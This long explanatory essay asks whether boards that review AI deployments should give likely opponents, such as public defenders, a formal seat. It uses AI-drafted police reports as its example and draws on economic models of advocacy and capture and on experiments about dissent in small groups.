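# Giving likely opponents of an AI deployment a formal seat on the board that reviews it

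## What does it mean to give an opponent a seat on an AI review board?

An AI review board approves, delays, refuses or formally advises on the deployment of an AI system, such as a company's public release of a new model or a government agency's adoption of a tool that a company built. Its members tend to be managers, lawyers and engineers, many of whom work for the organisation that wants the system. Some reformers would therefore reserve a seat for an opponent, meaning a person or group whose role, interests or stated views make them likely to argue against approval. Almost nobody has tried this on an AI board and measured the result, so most of the evidence comes from older settings such as courts, research ethics committees and utility regulators.

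### A tool that drafts police reports

Suppose a police department wants software that drafts incident reports from body-camera audio, and a city board has to approve it first. The best-known product of this kind is Draft One, from Axon, a large American supplier of body cameras. The digital-rights group EFF studied police emails and Axon's user manuals to learn how officers use it. An officer picks a recording, and a variant of ChatGPT turns the speech into a narrative, with bracketed gaps where the officer should add what the recording lacks. The officer corrects the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and pastes it into the department's records. Draft One does not keep the original draft after the officer closes the window.

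The department's case for Draft One is that it saves time. Axon claims that the tool halves the time officers spend writing, which appeals to the short-staffed Michigan departments in Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). The evidence for this is weak. Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomized trial in one department and found that the tool made no significant difference to how long officers' reports took. The Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center's *Recommendations for the Use of AI Police Report Technology and CVSA* (2025), a policy paper for that city's police overseers, cautions that officers in the trial may have needed longer to get used to the software and that nobody compared the accuracy of the reports. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the product after a three-month trial, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department*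 (2025).

The risk falls mostly on other people. A police report is often the only official account of an incident, as the ACLU (2024) points out, and prosecutors use it to decide whether to charge someone. The Berkeley center distinguishes two mistakes that a language model can make here. It can invent speech, or it can attribute real speech to the wrong person, so that an officer's order appears as the words of the man who received it. Techdirt's *Axon stories* include a case from Heber City, Utah, where report-writing software produced a report saying that an officer had turned into a frog. Anyone would catch that error, but a sentence attributed to the wrong speaker looks like any other sentence in the report.

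Cities differ in whom they ask to review such a purchase. San Francisco's surveillance board is part of the city's information-technology committee, while Oakland relies on nine unpaid volunteers, according to Government Technology. Under its municipal code, Chula Vista, near San Diego, picks people with backgrounds in data security, privacy, accounting, public safety and civil rights. The board in this example has a police commander, a city lawyer, some technologists and a criminology professor. They would ask whether the software works, whether it is lawful and secure, and what it costs.

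A public defender, a lawyer the government pays to represent people who cannot afford one, would read the same application with a trial in mind. In 2025 their California association sponsored a bill on AI-written police reports, which provides a good record of what public defenders want. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) sets out the bill's terms. Every page would carry a notice naming the AI program, and the officer would sign to confirm the facts. The software would log who had used it and on what footage. The department would have to keep the AI's first draft for as long as it kept the final report.

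That last demand challenged a choice Axon had made. One of its product managers, quoted by EFF, said the company did not store original drafts "by design", because it did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A technologist on the board might see the missing draft as tidy data handling, but a defence lawyer would see the loss of the best evidence of whether the officer or the software wrote the sentence that put a client in jail.

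The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, opposed the bill. It argued that the notice would give defence lawyers a way to discredit accurate reports, and that the definition of AI might cover spell-checkers. The governor signed the bill anyway, according to *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, from Senator Jesse Arreguín's office.

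### Who counts as an opponent

An independent member has no financial tie to the applicant. The criminology professor qualifies if Axon does not fund her work, however much she likes the tool. Independence removes one reason to approve the tool, but it doesn't give a member any reason to oppose it. San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21446* (2022) requires independence of all nine members of the city's Privacy Advisory Board, barring anyone with a prohibited financial interest in a business that sells surveillance equipment.

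A devil's advocate argues against a proposal because someone assigned them the task. The chair could assign it to the police commander for an evening. This is easy to arrange and needs no outsider, but the commander still wants the software, and everyone in the room knows it. Genuine dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view, so the chair cannot create it by assigning someone to disagree.

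The public defender is an opponent because of her job, and she may have no opinion about AI itself. Her duty is to her clients, who gain when somebody finds an error in a police report. Her job doesn't require her to vote no. The California association called AI "a very powerful and dangerous tool" and then asked for disclosure and records, which would leave the police free to use it.

A public defender on the board has a conflict of interest, and people object to it. When the city council of Richmond, California, put public defender Rachel Lorber on its police review commission, a fellow commissioner warned that what she learned in closed session could be used in lawsuits against the city, the Grandview Independent reported. The president of the police union asked what she would owe her clients. The city attorney answered that the city did not bar public defenders, though she might have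 to step aside from a matter that involved her office. Stepping aside suits a commission that hears complaints one at a time, but it suits the review of a report-writing tool much less well, because the tool could be used in a large share of the city's criminal cases, and the public defender's office would be defending many of the people in them.

A resident at the same meeting, who chaired a task force on reforming public safety, found the union president's worry ironic because he had sat on the task force for more than two years and, by her account, had obstructed its work. So public bodies do sometimes give seats to opponents, including opponents of reform.

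An affected group is made up of the people who bear a system's effects or errors, whether or not they use it. Here that means anyone whose words a body camera picks up, especially people the police arrest. Some may face more risk than others. The Berkeley center cites research that found bias in GPT-4 against African American Vernacular English, but notes that nobody has established whether the bias affects transcription. San Diego reserves at least four of its board's nine seats for members of organisations that serve communities with a history of disproportionate surveillance. A representative from such a group can describe how an inaccurate report affects a family, which a lawyer mostly knows from files. She may also support the tool, since someone who has waited an hour for a patrol car has reason to want officers to spend less time writing reports. Police officers are also an affected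 group, because they sign the reports and face discipline if the contents are false.

A declared critic is a harder case. EFF has publicly said that police should not use AI to write reports. Its dissent is genuine, and it is well informed because its staff read manuals that few board members would. But it reached its conclusion before any particular city filed an application. A public defender might agree to vote for a system if it stored first drafts, but it is hard to see what concession EFF could accept, and colleagues who can predict a member's vote may stop listening to the reasons. Yet excluding everyone with a published opinion would remove many of the people who know the product best. San Diego's ordinance makes room for critics by counting political advocacy among the ways a candidate can show an interest in privacy.

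### What the seat lets its holder do

The same public defender's power depends on the size of the board and whether its decisions are binding. With one vote on a board of nine, she needs four other votes to win. If the board only advises, her vote affects only the advice. According to Pasadena Now's *Oversight Commission Takes Up New Police-Technology Review Process* (2026), Pasadena's civilian police commission took up AI-assisted report writing in June 2026 as part of a plan to review new technology before the police adopt it, but the commission is "strictly advisory" and the city council keeps the final say. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has drafted a model law that would give a state public defender a vote on a body with binding powers.

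A veto would let an opponent on the board block the purchase alone. The closest thing to a veto over report-writing software came from outside any board, in King County, Washington, where the prosecutors' office told police that it would not accept narratives written with AI assistance. A department there could still buy Draft One, but it could not send the resulting narratives to the prosecutors who bring its cases. Prosecutors are usually the police's partners in court, so the strongest objection does not always come from the expected opponent.

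The holder of a non-voting seat can join the board's discussions but can't vote on its decisions. Oklahoma City's public safety advisory board has nine voting members and a non-voting police representative chosen by the chief, according to the City of Oklahoma City's *Council confirms members of Community Public Safety Advisory Board*. A public defender with a non-voting seat on an AI review board could question the vendor and hear the other members' doubts while they were still forming a view.

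An opponent who has only a right to be heard would give her evidence and leave. For example, Berkeley's council must hear from various parties, who could include her, before it approves a surveillance technology. If the rules also let an outside party submit evidence and challenge the application, that party is an intervenor. Intervenors are common in hearings on electricity prices.

A right to appeal starts after the decision, and it can mean a right to challenge either the approval itself or what the system did to one person. The White House's 2025 memorandum to federal agencies, M-25-21, provides for the second kind. According to Mondaq's summary, agencies should offer timely human review to individuals harmed by a high-impact AI decision. A defendant who wins that kind of appeal gets one report corrected, but the department keeps using the software.

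### Who approves AI systems now

The organization proposing an AI deployment very often decides whether to approve it. At AI companies, executives or directors decide on releases, sometimes with a committee such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Federal agencies also judge their own proposals. The White House memorandum required the larger ones to set up their own AI governance boards, and Hunton lists what agencies must do before a high-impact use, including testing and a written impact assessment.

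City councils are the clearest case of someone else making the decision. Berkeley's council may approve a surveillance technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, safeguards are in place, civil liberties are not unduly burdened, and the city has no reasonable alternative. The Berkeley center reads the ordinance as covering report-writing software because the software extracts new information about people from camera recordings. A city that classified the same product as office software could buy it without such a review.

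A reserved seat does little where the purchase never reaches the board, and many police tools get no outside review. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI analysis of police video, mentions a system for analysing body-camera audio that two American departments used routinely although nobody had assessed its accuracy. In Frederick, Colorado, a police administrator wrote to Axon after receiving a public records request: "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them." Having a board does not guarantee review either. San Diego's privacy board learned nothing in advance about a police contract for a product called Flock Nova, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). KPBS (2024) reported that in 2024 the board could not meet until the council filled seats that the mayor had left empty.

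### What would count as a better decision

An opponent might reduce harmful approvals, which in the example means approvals of a tool that adds false statements to reports and brings innocent people to court. She might also affect how often the board wrongly refuses a tool that would have done more good than harm. Human officers write biased and mistaken reports too, and software might eventually do better. A public defender with a veto could prevent every harmful approval by refusing every tool, but some of those refusals would be wrong.

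An opponent may have most to offer when the board is deciding what conditions to attach to an approval. The Berkeley center suggests keeping the software out of cases that involve arrests or possible felony charges, testing its accuracy independently before deployment, and making Axon store the city's data apart from other customers'. Conditions can be more restrictive than they seem. The public defenders told California legislators that Draft One could meet every demand in their bill with a change of settings. EFF concluded that Draft One could not comply, because it kept no first draft, and that the bill would make its use unlawful. If EFF was right, requiring a first draft to be kept amounted to a ban until Axon changed the product. A board would want to know that before voting, but these two opponents of the tool would have given it opposite answers.

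Acceptance by the people affected is another measure, and it can change independently of the others. Residents may trust a board more because a public defender sits on it, even if she loses every vote and the police get exactly the tool they asked for. Acceptance can also fall when a board adopts sound conditions, if officers resent them as an accusation.

Most studies measure only one of these outcomes. Experimenters who give a group a problem with a known answer can count correct decisions, but they learn little about conditions or public trust. Surveys can show whether people thought a procedure was fair, but not whether it reached the right result. Refusals are hard to interpret even when researchers can count them. Anchorage's police gave up Draft One after their own trial, so if a board with a public defender on it refused such a tool, that would not show that she had caused the refusal.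 Wrongful refusals are the hardest to detect, because a tool that nobody used leaves no record of the mistakes it would have prevented.

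## Why might a built-in opponent improve a decision?

The police department and its vendor know more about the report-writing software than the board does, because they have run trials and watched officers correct drafts. A public defender on the board might expose something they left out, or find a problem that nobody had looked for. Economists have modelled both possibilities. Legal scholars have added that she might also stop the board from growing too close to the applicant.

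### When the applicant can stay silent

Even if the penalties for lying to the board are so heavy that everything in the application is true, the vendor can still leave things out. If it tested the software in quiet rooms and beside busy roads, it can submit just the quiet-room results. Economists call this a persuasion game. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) defines it as a game in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence the buyers' actions. One of the paper's examples is a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model will cost less over its lifetime than some competing models. The chart may be accurate, but the customer should still wonder about the furnaces it leaves out.

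A board can learn what vendors would rather withhold, even without an opponent, if it is sceptical enough to assume the worst of any vendor that stays silent. Suppose every vendor knows its software's error rate and can prove it, and the board knows that they can. The vendor with the lowest error rate will publish it. The board then infers that the silent vendors are all worse, which gives the second-best vendor a reason to publish too. The same reasoning applies to each remaining vendor until only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing, and by then the board knows every vendor's error rate.

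In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that a decision-maker may not need competition between parties who want different things if it is strategically sophisticated and knows both which facts matter and what the parties want. An unsophisticated decision-maker, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy*, learns only what someone tells it. Parties with conflicting aims help because they make it more likely that someone will want to disclose a given fact.

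Most city boards probably fall somewhere in between. A board can draw conclusions from a gap in an application only if it notices the gap. A public defender would notice some gaps that her colleagues missed, such as Draft One's unsaved first drafts.

But competition does not generally protect a board that is naive or badly informed. According to Milgrom and Roberts, it helps much more when the parties' interests are sharply opposed, because a fact that hurts one side then helps the other. Two vendors of rival report-writing tools would compete hard, but both would keep quiet about a weakness their products shared. The public defender has no such reason to keep quiet. However, the parties in this kind of model already have the facts, and she may not. If only the vendor has the busy-road results, her wish to reveal them does not help the board.

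### Why one neutral investigator may search only one side

The board could instead hire a neutral analyst to look for evidence on both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason why two partisans might find more evidence. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993), a lecture that draws on their joint work, sets out a simple version of the argument that fits the police software fairly well.

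Suppose the board approves the software if it sees only evidence for it, refuses it if it sees only evidence against it, and extends a trial if it sees both or neither. The analyst can search for favourable evidence, unfavourable evidence or both. Each search takes an amount of effort K and succeeds with probability x. The board cannot observe her effort or write a contract that describes good evidence in advance, so it pays according to the decision. It pays her w if it approves or refuses, and nothing if it extends the trial, because otherwise she could collect the money without searching.

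If she searches one side only, she expects to earn xw − K. If she searches both, she gets paid only when exactly one search succeeds, so she expects 2x(1 − x)w − 2K. The second search therefore changes her expected earnings by xw(1 − 2x) − K. When x is a half or more, this change is negative however large the reward. With x at 0.6, one search gives her a 60% chance of being paid, and a second search cuts the chance to 48% while doubling her effort. Once she has found a good argument for the software, finding a good argument against it would lose her the reward, so she can mislead the board without hiding anything, by not looking for one.

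The board could hire two advocates and pay one only if it approves the deployment and the other only if it refuses. Each is paid when his own search succeeds and his rival's fails, which has probability x(1 − x), or 24% here. A reward of K/[x(1 − x)] is just enough, on average, to cover the search cost K. If a search costs $1,000, the winner receives about $4,170, and the board spends an average of $2,000 for both searches.

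This argument depends heavily on paying people according to the board's decision. Tirole notes that if the board could pay K/x for each piece of evidence, one analyst would do as well as two advocates. AI boards can sometimes come close to this by paying a laboratory to run a fixed set of tests on quiet and noisy recordings, whatever the results. An opponent should therefore add most where nobody can list the tests in advance. Tirole also admits to overstating the case, because people close to a decision often remember who argued well, which helps those people's careers. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper that also considers contracts paying for information itself, still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

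A drawback of using advocates is that one who comes across evidence for the other side has no reason to share it. Tirole gives the example of an environment ministry that discovers how expensive it is to curb pollution. A board may then choose the middle option too often, because one side is hiding a bad result and the other has found nothing. Tirole calls this "excessive balancing". A single investigator tends to cause the opposite error. If he finds two results that cancel out, he may conceal one to show that he has been working. Which error is worse for the police software depends on whether an extended trial uses training videos, which hurts nobody, or real arrests, which exposes defendants to the software's mistakes.

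The order in which the advocates work also matters. Beniers and colleagues divided the time for searching into two periods. If both advocates search throughout, one may see the other succeed early. She can then hope only for the middle outcome, so the board has to reward that outcome to keep her working, and it ends up paying the advocates more than enough to compensate them for their effort. The board can avoid much of this expense by letting one side finish before the other starts. A board reviewing an AI deployment could do this by giving the opponent the completed application and some weeks to investigate, but this would mean a slower decision or a shorter search.

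All of this assumes that the board makes good use of what it hears, which Tirole calls a strong assumption. Psychologists have tested this assumption in laboratory experiments on adversarial procedure.

### An opponent who isn't paid to win

A public defender earns the same salary whatever the board decides, so she needs some other reason to search for evidence. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) found that disagreement can be that reason. The adviser in their model wants the same thing as the decision-maker, earns nothing from the outcome, and has no special skill. The two differ only in what they expect the truth to be.

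Suppose the board thinks the software misattributes speech in 2% of reports, and the public defender thinks the figure is 6%. She expects good evidence to move the board towards her view, so she has a reason to gather it. An adviser who also believed 2% would lack that reason, because he would expect the evidence, on average, to leave the board's estimate unchanged. The board also knows that the public defender might withhold reassuring results. If she presents no evidence, it will suspect that she found such results and lower its estimate, which gives her a second reason to look for hard evidence.

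Disagreeing with the board gives an adviser a reason to search for evidence, but it also leads her to withhold results that would push the board away from her view. Che and Kartik found that the decision-maker does best with an adviser who disagrees at least a little, because a small disagreement gives the adviser a real incentive to search and leads her to conceal very little. They did not find that more disagreement is always better, which is a reason to hesitate before seating the fiercest critic available.

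They also distinguished opinions from preferences. Someone who wants the software blocked but agrees with the board about its error rate does not expect evidence to change the board's mind, so she has less reason to look for it. If she disagrees with the board and also has a preference that points the same way, she works harder than she would because of the disagreement alone. A public defender who distrusts the software and has clients to protect may therefore be a better investigator than a colleague who dislikes it only because it makes her job harder.

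Giving the adviser the decision weakens her incentive to gather evidence, because she no longer has to persuade anyone. Che and Kartik studied full delegation rather than vetoes, but a veto could have some of the same effect. A public defender with a veto would have less need for evidence that would convince a police commander.

### When the board grows close to the applicant

The argument so far assumes that the board wants the right answer but lacks information. A board may also come to favour the applicant, which political scientists call regulatory capture. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) describes a report in which associates of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader portrayed the US Food and Drug Administration as controlled by industry. They criticised the agency for trying to educate firms that broke the rules instead of punishing them.

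In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to a collection of studies on regulatory capture, Moss and Carpenter think that accounts of capture often exaggerate it. They call capture strong when it makes regulation do more harm than good, and weak when regulation still does good but less than it could. They suspect that strong capture is rare. Their collection also describes cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's worldview and sincerely believe they are serving the public. That seems a more likely danger than bribery for an AI board made up of technologists. The possible remedies Moss and Carpenter list include consumer representation and devil's advocates inside agencies.

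Nolan McCarty has written about complex industries, where honest regulators may rely on firms because nobody else understands the business. An opponent with no expertise of her own would do little to reduce that reliance.

In *Tripartism* (1991), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a stronger remedy. They would give a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a place in its negotiations with the firm, and the same power to bring enforcement action. A public defender with these powers could read the vendor's test results, bargain over the conditions of approval, and go to court if the department broke them. A reserved seat alone gives her a place in the negotiations, but not the information or the enforcement power.

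They started from a game the political scientist John Scholz had used to describe enforcement. A firm can cooperate by honouring the purpose of the rules, or it can evade them. The agency can cooperate by being flexible about details, or it can punish every technical breach. With invented payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. In a single encounter, each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

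Repeated encounters can change this. Cooperation can last if each side cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move, provided both care enough about the future. With these payoffs, each must value the next encounter more than half as much as the present one, after allowing for the chance that it never happens. So it helps if the same inspector deals with the same firm for years, but that is also how firms capture inspectors. Rotating inspectors reduces this danger but makes cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a third party so that the long relationships could continue under supervision.

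They modelled capture as the agency counting the firm's gains as partly its own. Suppose it gives the firm's payoff a weight between 0 and 1, and its own payoff the remainder. When the agency harasses a compliant firm, the agency gains 1 and the firm loses 3, so the agency stops harassing once the weight passes a quarter. When it punishes an evasive firm, the agency gains 2 and the firm loses 2, so it keeps punishing until the weight reaches a half. Between a quarter and a half, the agency leaves compliant firms alone and still punishes evasive ones. A firm that understands this will comply, and both sides get 3 instead of 2. Above a half, the firm can evade the rules without being punished.

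| Type of capture | Firm and agency before | Firm and agency after | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | rises from 4 to 6 |
| Zero-sum | 2 and 2 | 4 and 0 | stays at 4 |
| Inefficient | 3 and 3 | 4 and 0 | falls from 6 to 4 |

This is why Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that some capture is desirable. They thought inefficient capture was more widespread than the zero-sum kind, since most regulators already prefer cooperation to punishment. In an earlier study that Braithwaite co-wrote, a third of the 96 Australian agencies had not prosecuted anyone in three years. On an AI board, efficient capture might mean that a vendor reports faults early because it trusts the board not to overreact. A public defender who attacked every such understanding would destroy a useful arrangement. She would do more good by stepping in when the vendor broke its promises and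 the board did nothing.

The public defender would be more effective if the board could threaten something besides refusal. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes a pyramid of penalties that rises from persuasion through warning letters, fines and prosecution to the loss of a licence. An agency whose only penalty is drastic rarely dares to use it. A board that can only approve or refuse has the same problem, and the public defender can't ask it for anything more moderate.

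A firm might try to capture the public interest group as well. In response, *Tripartism* relies partly on rival groups that could step in. A footnote describes how the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, where one co-author worked in the early 1980s, handled invitations to sit on technical standards committees. It had the resources to take up only about 50 at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew the federation could still turn up. A public defender's office with few staff could do the same with routine AI applications.

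*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a published reply to Ayres and Braithwaite, objected that they did not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, and that their proposals were therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. The objection is serious because giving a group power makes it worth influencing. A vendor might fund the group's research, or hint that a reasonable group will keep its seat. Rival groups are a safeguard only if they exist, can see what is happening, and have some way to take over. Ayres and Braithwaite called their own case purely theoretical and called for trials to find out where it held.

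### Critics with access but no vote

McDonnell and Schwarcz (2011), in *Regulatory Contrarians*, propose a more limited role than a voting seat. A regulatory contrarian has privileged access to a regulator but keeps some independence from it, for instance through a separate budget or staff. Her job is to study the regulator's work and report on its failings. She does not need a vote because her influence comes from persuasion, helped by her position and her access to officials and the press.

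In financial regulation, McDonnell and Schwarcz found ombudsmen, consumer representatives (American insurance regulators have some), investigators and research offices acting as contrarians. The ombudsmen and consumer representatives dealt only with consumer protection and services, while the investigators and researchers could use only particular methods. McDonnell and Schwarcz claim only that contrarians can "modestly limit" the risk that regulators will fail to make new rules or change old ones in response to new dangers.

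An AI board will recognize that problem, since a vendor can change its model after the board has approved it. A contrarian could keep asking whether last year's approval still made sense. She would have no vote and could get her way only by convincing people, so she would also keep the incentive that Che and Kartik describe. But the board could ignore her, and probably would if it were captured.

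### What the seat is worth

How much an opponent helps depends on her access and on whether the board can check what she says. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of applications contain a serious hazard and that the applicant reveals it a quarter of the time. Out of 1,000 applications, 200 contain a hazard. The board hears about 50 of these and unknowingly approves the other 150, or 15% of all applications. It can't solve this by refusing every applicant who reports no hazard, because the 800 safe applicants have none to report, and it would block more than five safe systems for every dangerous one.

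If an opponent with full access to the applicant's tests joins the board and finds 60% of the missed hazards, she catches 90 and leaves 60, or 6% of all applications. She also raises false alarms about 30% of the safe applications, or 240. If the board correctly dismisses 80% of those alarms, it wrongly delays 48 safe systems. The seat then prevents 90 harmful approvals and causes 48 wrongful delays, so it does more good than harm whenever a missed hazard is more than 48/90, or about 0.53, times as harmful as a wrongful delay.

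| Missed hazards she finds | False alarms the board sees through | Hazards caught per 1,000 | Wrongful delays per 1,000 | The seat pays if a missed hazard costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 90 | 48 | 0.53 delays |
| 60% | none | 90 | 240 | 2.7 delays |
| 10% | 80% | 15 | 48 | 3.2 delays |
| 10% | none | 15 | 240 | 16 delays |

If the board can't check her claims, the threshold becomes five times as high. If she lacks access and finds only 10% of the missed hazards, it becomes six times as high, even if the board checks well. Access and checking therefore matter as much as the seat. A city that gave a public defender a vote but let the vendor keep its test results confidential would be in the third row at best. It would get much less from the seat, though the seat might still be worth having, since a false statement that sends someone to jail could easily be worse than three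 delayed purchases.

To check the opponent's alarms, the board has to tell true ones from false ones. If it indiscriminately ignored 80% of them, it would catch 18 hazards and wrongly delay 48 safe systems. That gives a threshold of 2.7, the same as if it had believed them all.

The example leaves out a possible benefit, which is that applicants who expect the opponent to find a hazard have less to gain by hiding it. If her presence led applicants to reveal half of their hazards instead of a quarter, and she found 60% of the rest, the board would miss only 40 in every 1,000 applications. With good checking, the threshold would fall to about 0.44. This benefit depends on applicants believing that she will see their test results.

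## Does one dissenting or affected member change what a group decides?

A public defender who finds a hazard in the police software has only one of the board's nine votes, so whether the board acts depends largely on how the other eight members respond to her dissent. Psychologists have studied responses to dissent in small groups solving invented problems, and economists have studied juries, which courts draw partly at random. In both settings, changing who takes part can change the decision, though neither is much like an AI review board.

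### When each member knows something different

Members of a board usually know different things. The police commander knows how officers write reports, the technologist has read the manual, and the public defender has seen what a bad report does in court. Groups can be bad at combining what their members know. In a 1985 experiment by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information. Only 18% did when the experimenters divided the information so that each member's share made a worse option look best, even though the members still had all of it between them. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile.

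Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps groups decide. They asked students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student's sheet listed only six points per candidate, with three good and three bad for the best candidate and four good and two bad for each of the others. The students memorised their sheets, wrote down their preference, and then met in threes to reach a unanimous choice.

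| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

In the second row, nobody began by arguing for the best pilot, but about a quarter of the groups chose him. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. Some of those facts were about the pilot nobody had picked. One group that agreed named its favourite and stopped without exchanging any facts about the candidates.

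A public defender might therefore help a board even when she is wrong about the software, because colleagues who have to answer her will recheck the vendor's tests. But the evidence for this is fairly weak. If one more of the 28 agreeing groups had chosen the best pilot, the difference between 7% and 26% would not have been statistically significant at the 5% level. The benefit of having a member who is right is larger and statistically stronger. It may still be overstated, because the experimenters had to build those groups around the few students who had picked the best pilot from incomplete information, and these students may have been better judges than the rest.

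In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment, groups with one dissenter against two succeeded 44% of the time, about as often as groups with a three-way split (43%). That is encouraging for a single reserved seat, but earlier results were less so. Stasser and Titus found that groups split into two camps chose correctly 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups that agreed. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and several of the same researchers, groups with one dissenter succeeded 5% of the time and groups without one never did. Groups in which all three members disagreed reached 50%, but there were only three options, so one member had to be right from the start. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran their new experiment because, they say, neither earlier one fully controlled which members preferred which option.

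The experimenters had also told the students that a correct answer existed. Jarrett (2009), in *How to improve group decision making*, reports a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, in which groups did better on problems with a correct answer than when seeking a consensus opinion. A city board faces both kinds of question. There is a correct answer, at least in principle, to how often the software attributes words to the wrong speaker, but not to how many such errors are worth an hour of an officer's time.

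### Can a board assign someone to disagree?

A group that wants disagreement can get it most easily by appointing a devil's advocate. Early research favoured the practice. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared groups that used a devil's advocate with groups that sought consensus. The devil's advocate groups made significantly better recommendations than their average member did working alone, but the consensus groups did not. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from hearing the opposite view and how much from having an organised discussion.

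Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, has long doubted that assigned dissent works. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes two experiments. In the first, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They all favoured a low sum. The messages each saw from the others were scripted, and in some groups one supposed colleague argued for a high award. The arguments were the same in each case, but some participants believed they were the colleague's real opinion, while others learned that the experimenter had asked the colleague to take that position.

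Participants who thought they faced a real dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their own position. Facing a devil's advocate seemed to make them surer of what they already believed.

The second experiment, published in 2001, used a management problem to compare a real dissenter, whom nobody had asked to argue, with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants either did not know the advocate's real view, knew that she privately agreed with them, or knew that she believed what she was arguing. Only the real dissenter led people to come up with more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate who believed her own argument did no better than the other two, although she used the same script as the real dissenter.

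This result raises a problem for reserved seats. A public defender means what she says, but her colleagues know that the city put her on the board because she was likely to say it. If the rules describe her place as the opponent's seat, her colleagues may discount her arguments as part of the job. A city could reduce this risk by reserving the seat for a public defender and leaving her free to support applications. Once she had voted for one or two tools, the others would have more reason to believe that her objections were sincere. Nobody in these experiments held a permanent seat, so we don't know whether the problem fades as colleagues get to know each other.

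Nemeth measured people's thoughts and the solutions they listed, not whether a group reached the right decision. Her participants also read scripted messages on a screen, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues caution that reading a different opinion may not have the same effects as arguing about it in a group. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an earlier paper by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, describes an experiment that was closer to a real meeting. It put 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the outset and others were divided, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

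A devil's advocate seems to be a weak substitute for a genuine dissenter. In a review of this research, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) reach a milder verdict than Nemeth's, concluding that assigned dissent reduces the bias, but less than genuine dissent does. They also report that the bias is stronger in groups with a directive leader, so a chair who opened the meeting by praising the police software could undo some of the good that the public defender's presence might do.

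Real disagreement and a devil's advocate may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups divide money between two alternatives over a series of decisions. People tend to persist with a losing choice or even put more into it, but this tendency fell in groups whose members really disagreed and who also used a devil's advocate. An AI board faces the same temptation when a tool it approved last year comes up for renewal, since refusing would mean admitting a mistake. It could keep the public defender and, for renewals, also ask a member who voted for the tool to argue against it.

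A more recent review, *Better Than Individuals?* (O'Connor and Nemeth, 2019), makes the stronger claim that dissent on balance improves decisions and creativity, even when the dissenter is wrong or the group does not value her. It also concludes that dissent should be authentic. Nemeth ran some of the main experiments, so the review is not an independent check on them.

### The Catholic Church's devil's advocate

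The best-known devil's advocate held a permanent office. In 1587, according to Spirituality & Health, the Catholic Church began requiring someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. He might claim that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. He had far more time than a committee member who plays the role for an evening, because a case could last decades or even centuries. In 1983 the Church streamlined the procedure and removed the office's traditional role.

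The rise in canonisations after the Church removed the devil's advocate doesn't prove, as people sometimes claim, that the office had been holding back weak candidates. The same reform shortened the whole route to sainthood, so more candidates would probably have reached the end of it even with a devil's advocate in place. A pope who wanted more saints would also have had reason both to simplify the procedure and to approve more people under it. Showing that the office had improved decisions would require a way to tell which of the new saints the Church should have turned down, and the number of canonisations doesn't provide one.

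The Church still heard objections when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood. It invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. He had a right to be heard but no vote. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he made the scrutiny more careful, but she offers no evidence.

### What juries show about affected members

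In real institutions, it is hard to tell what difference a member makes because the people who choose members usually have reasons for their choices. A city that gives a public defender a seat, for example, may already be suspicious of police technology. Juries partly avoid this problem because American courts assign each trial a random pool of citizens, from which the lawyers and judge choose the jurors. Some defendants therefore get a more sympathetic pool by luck.

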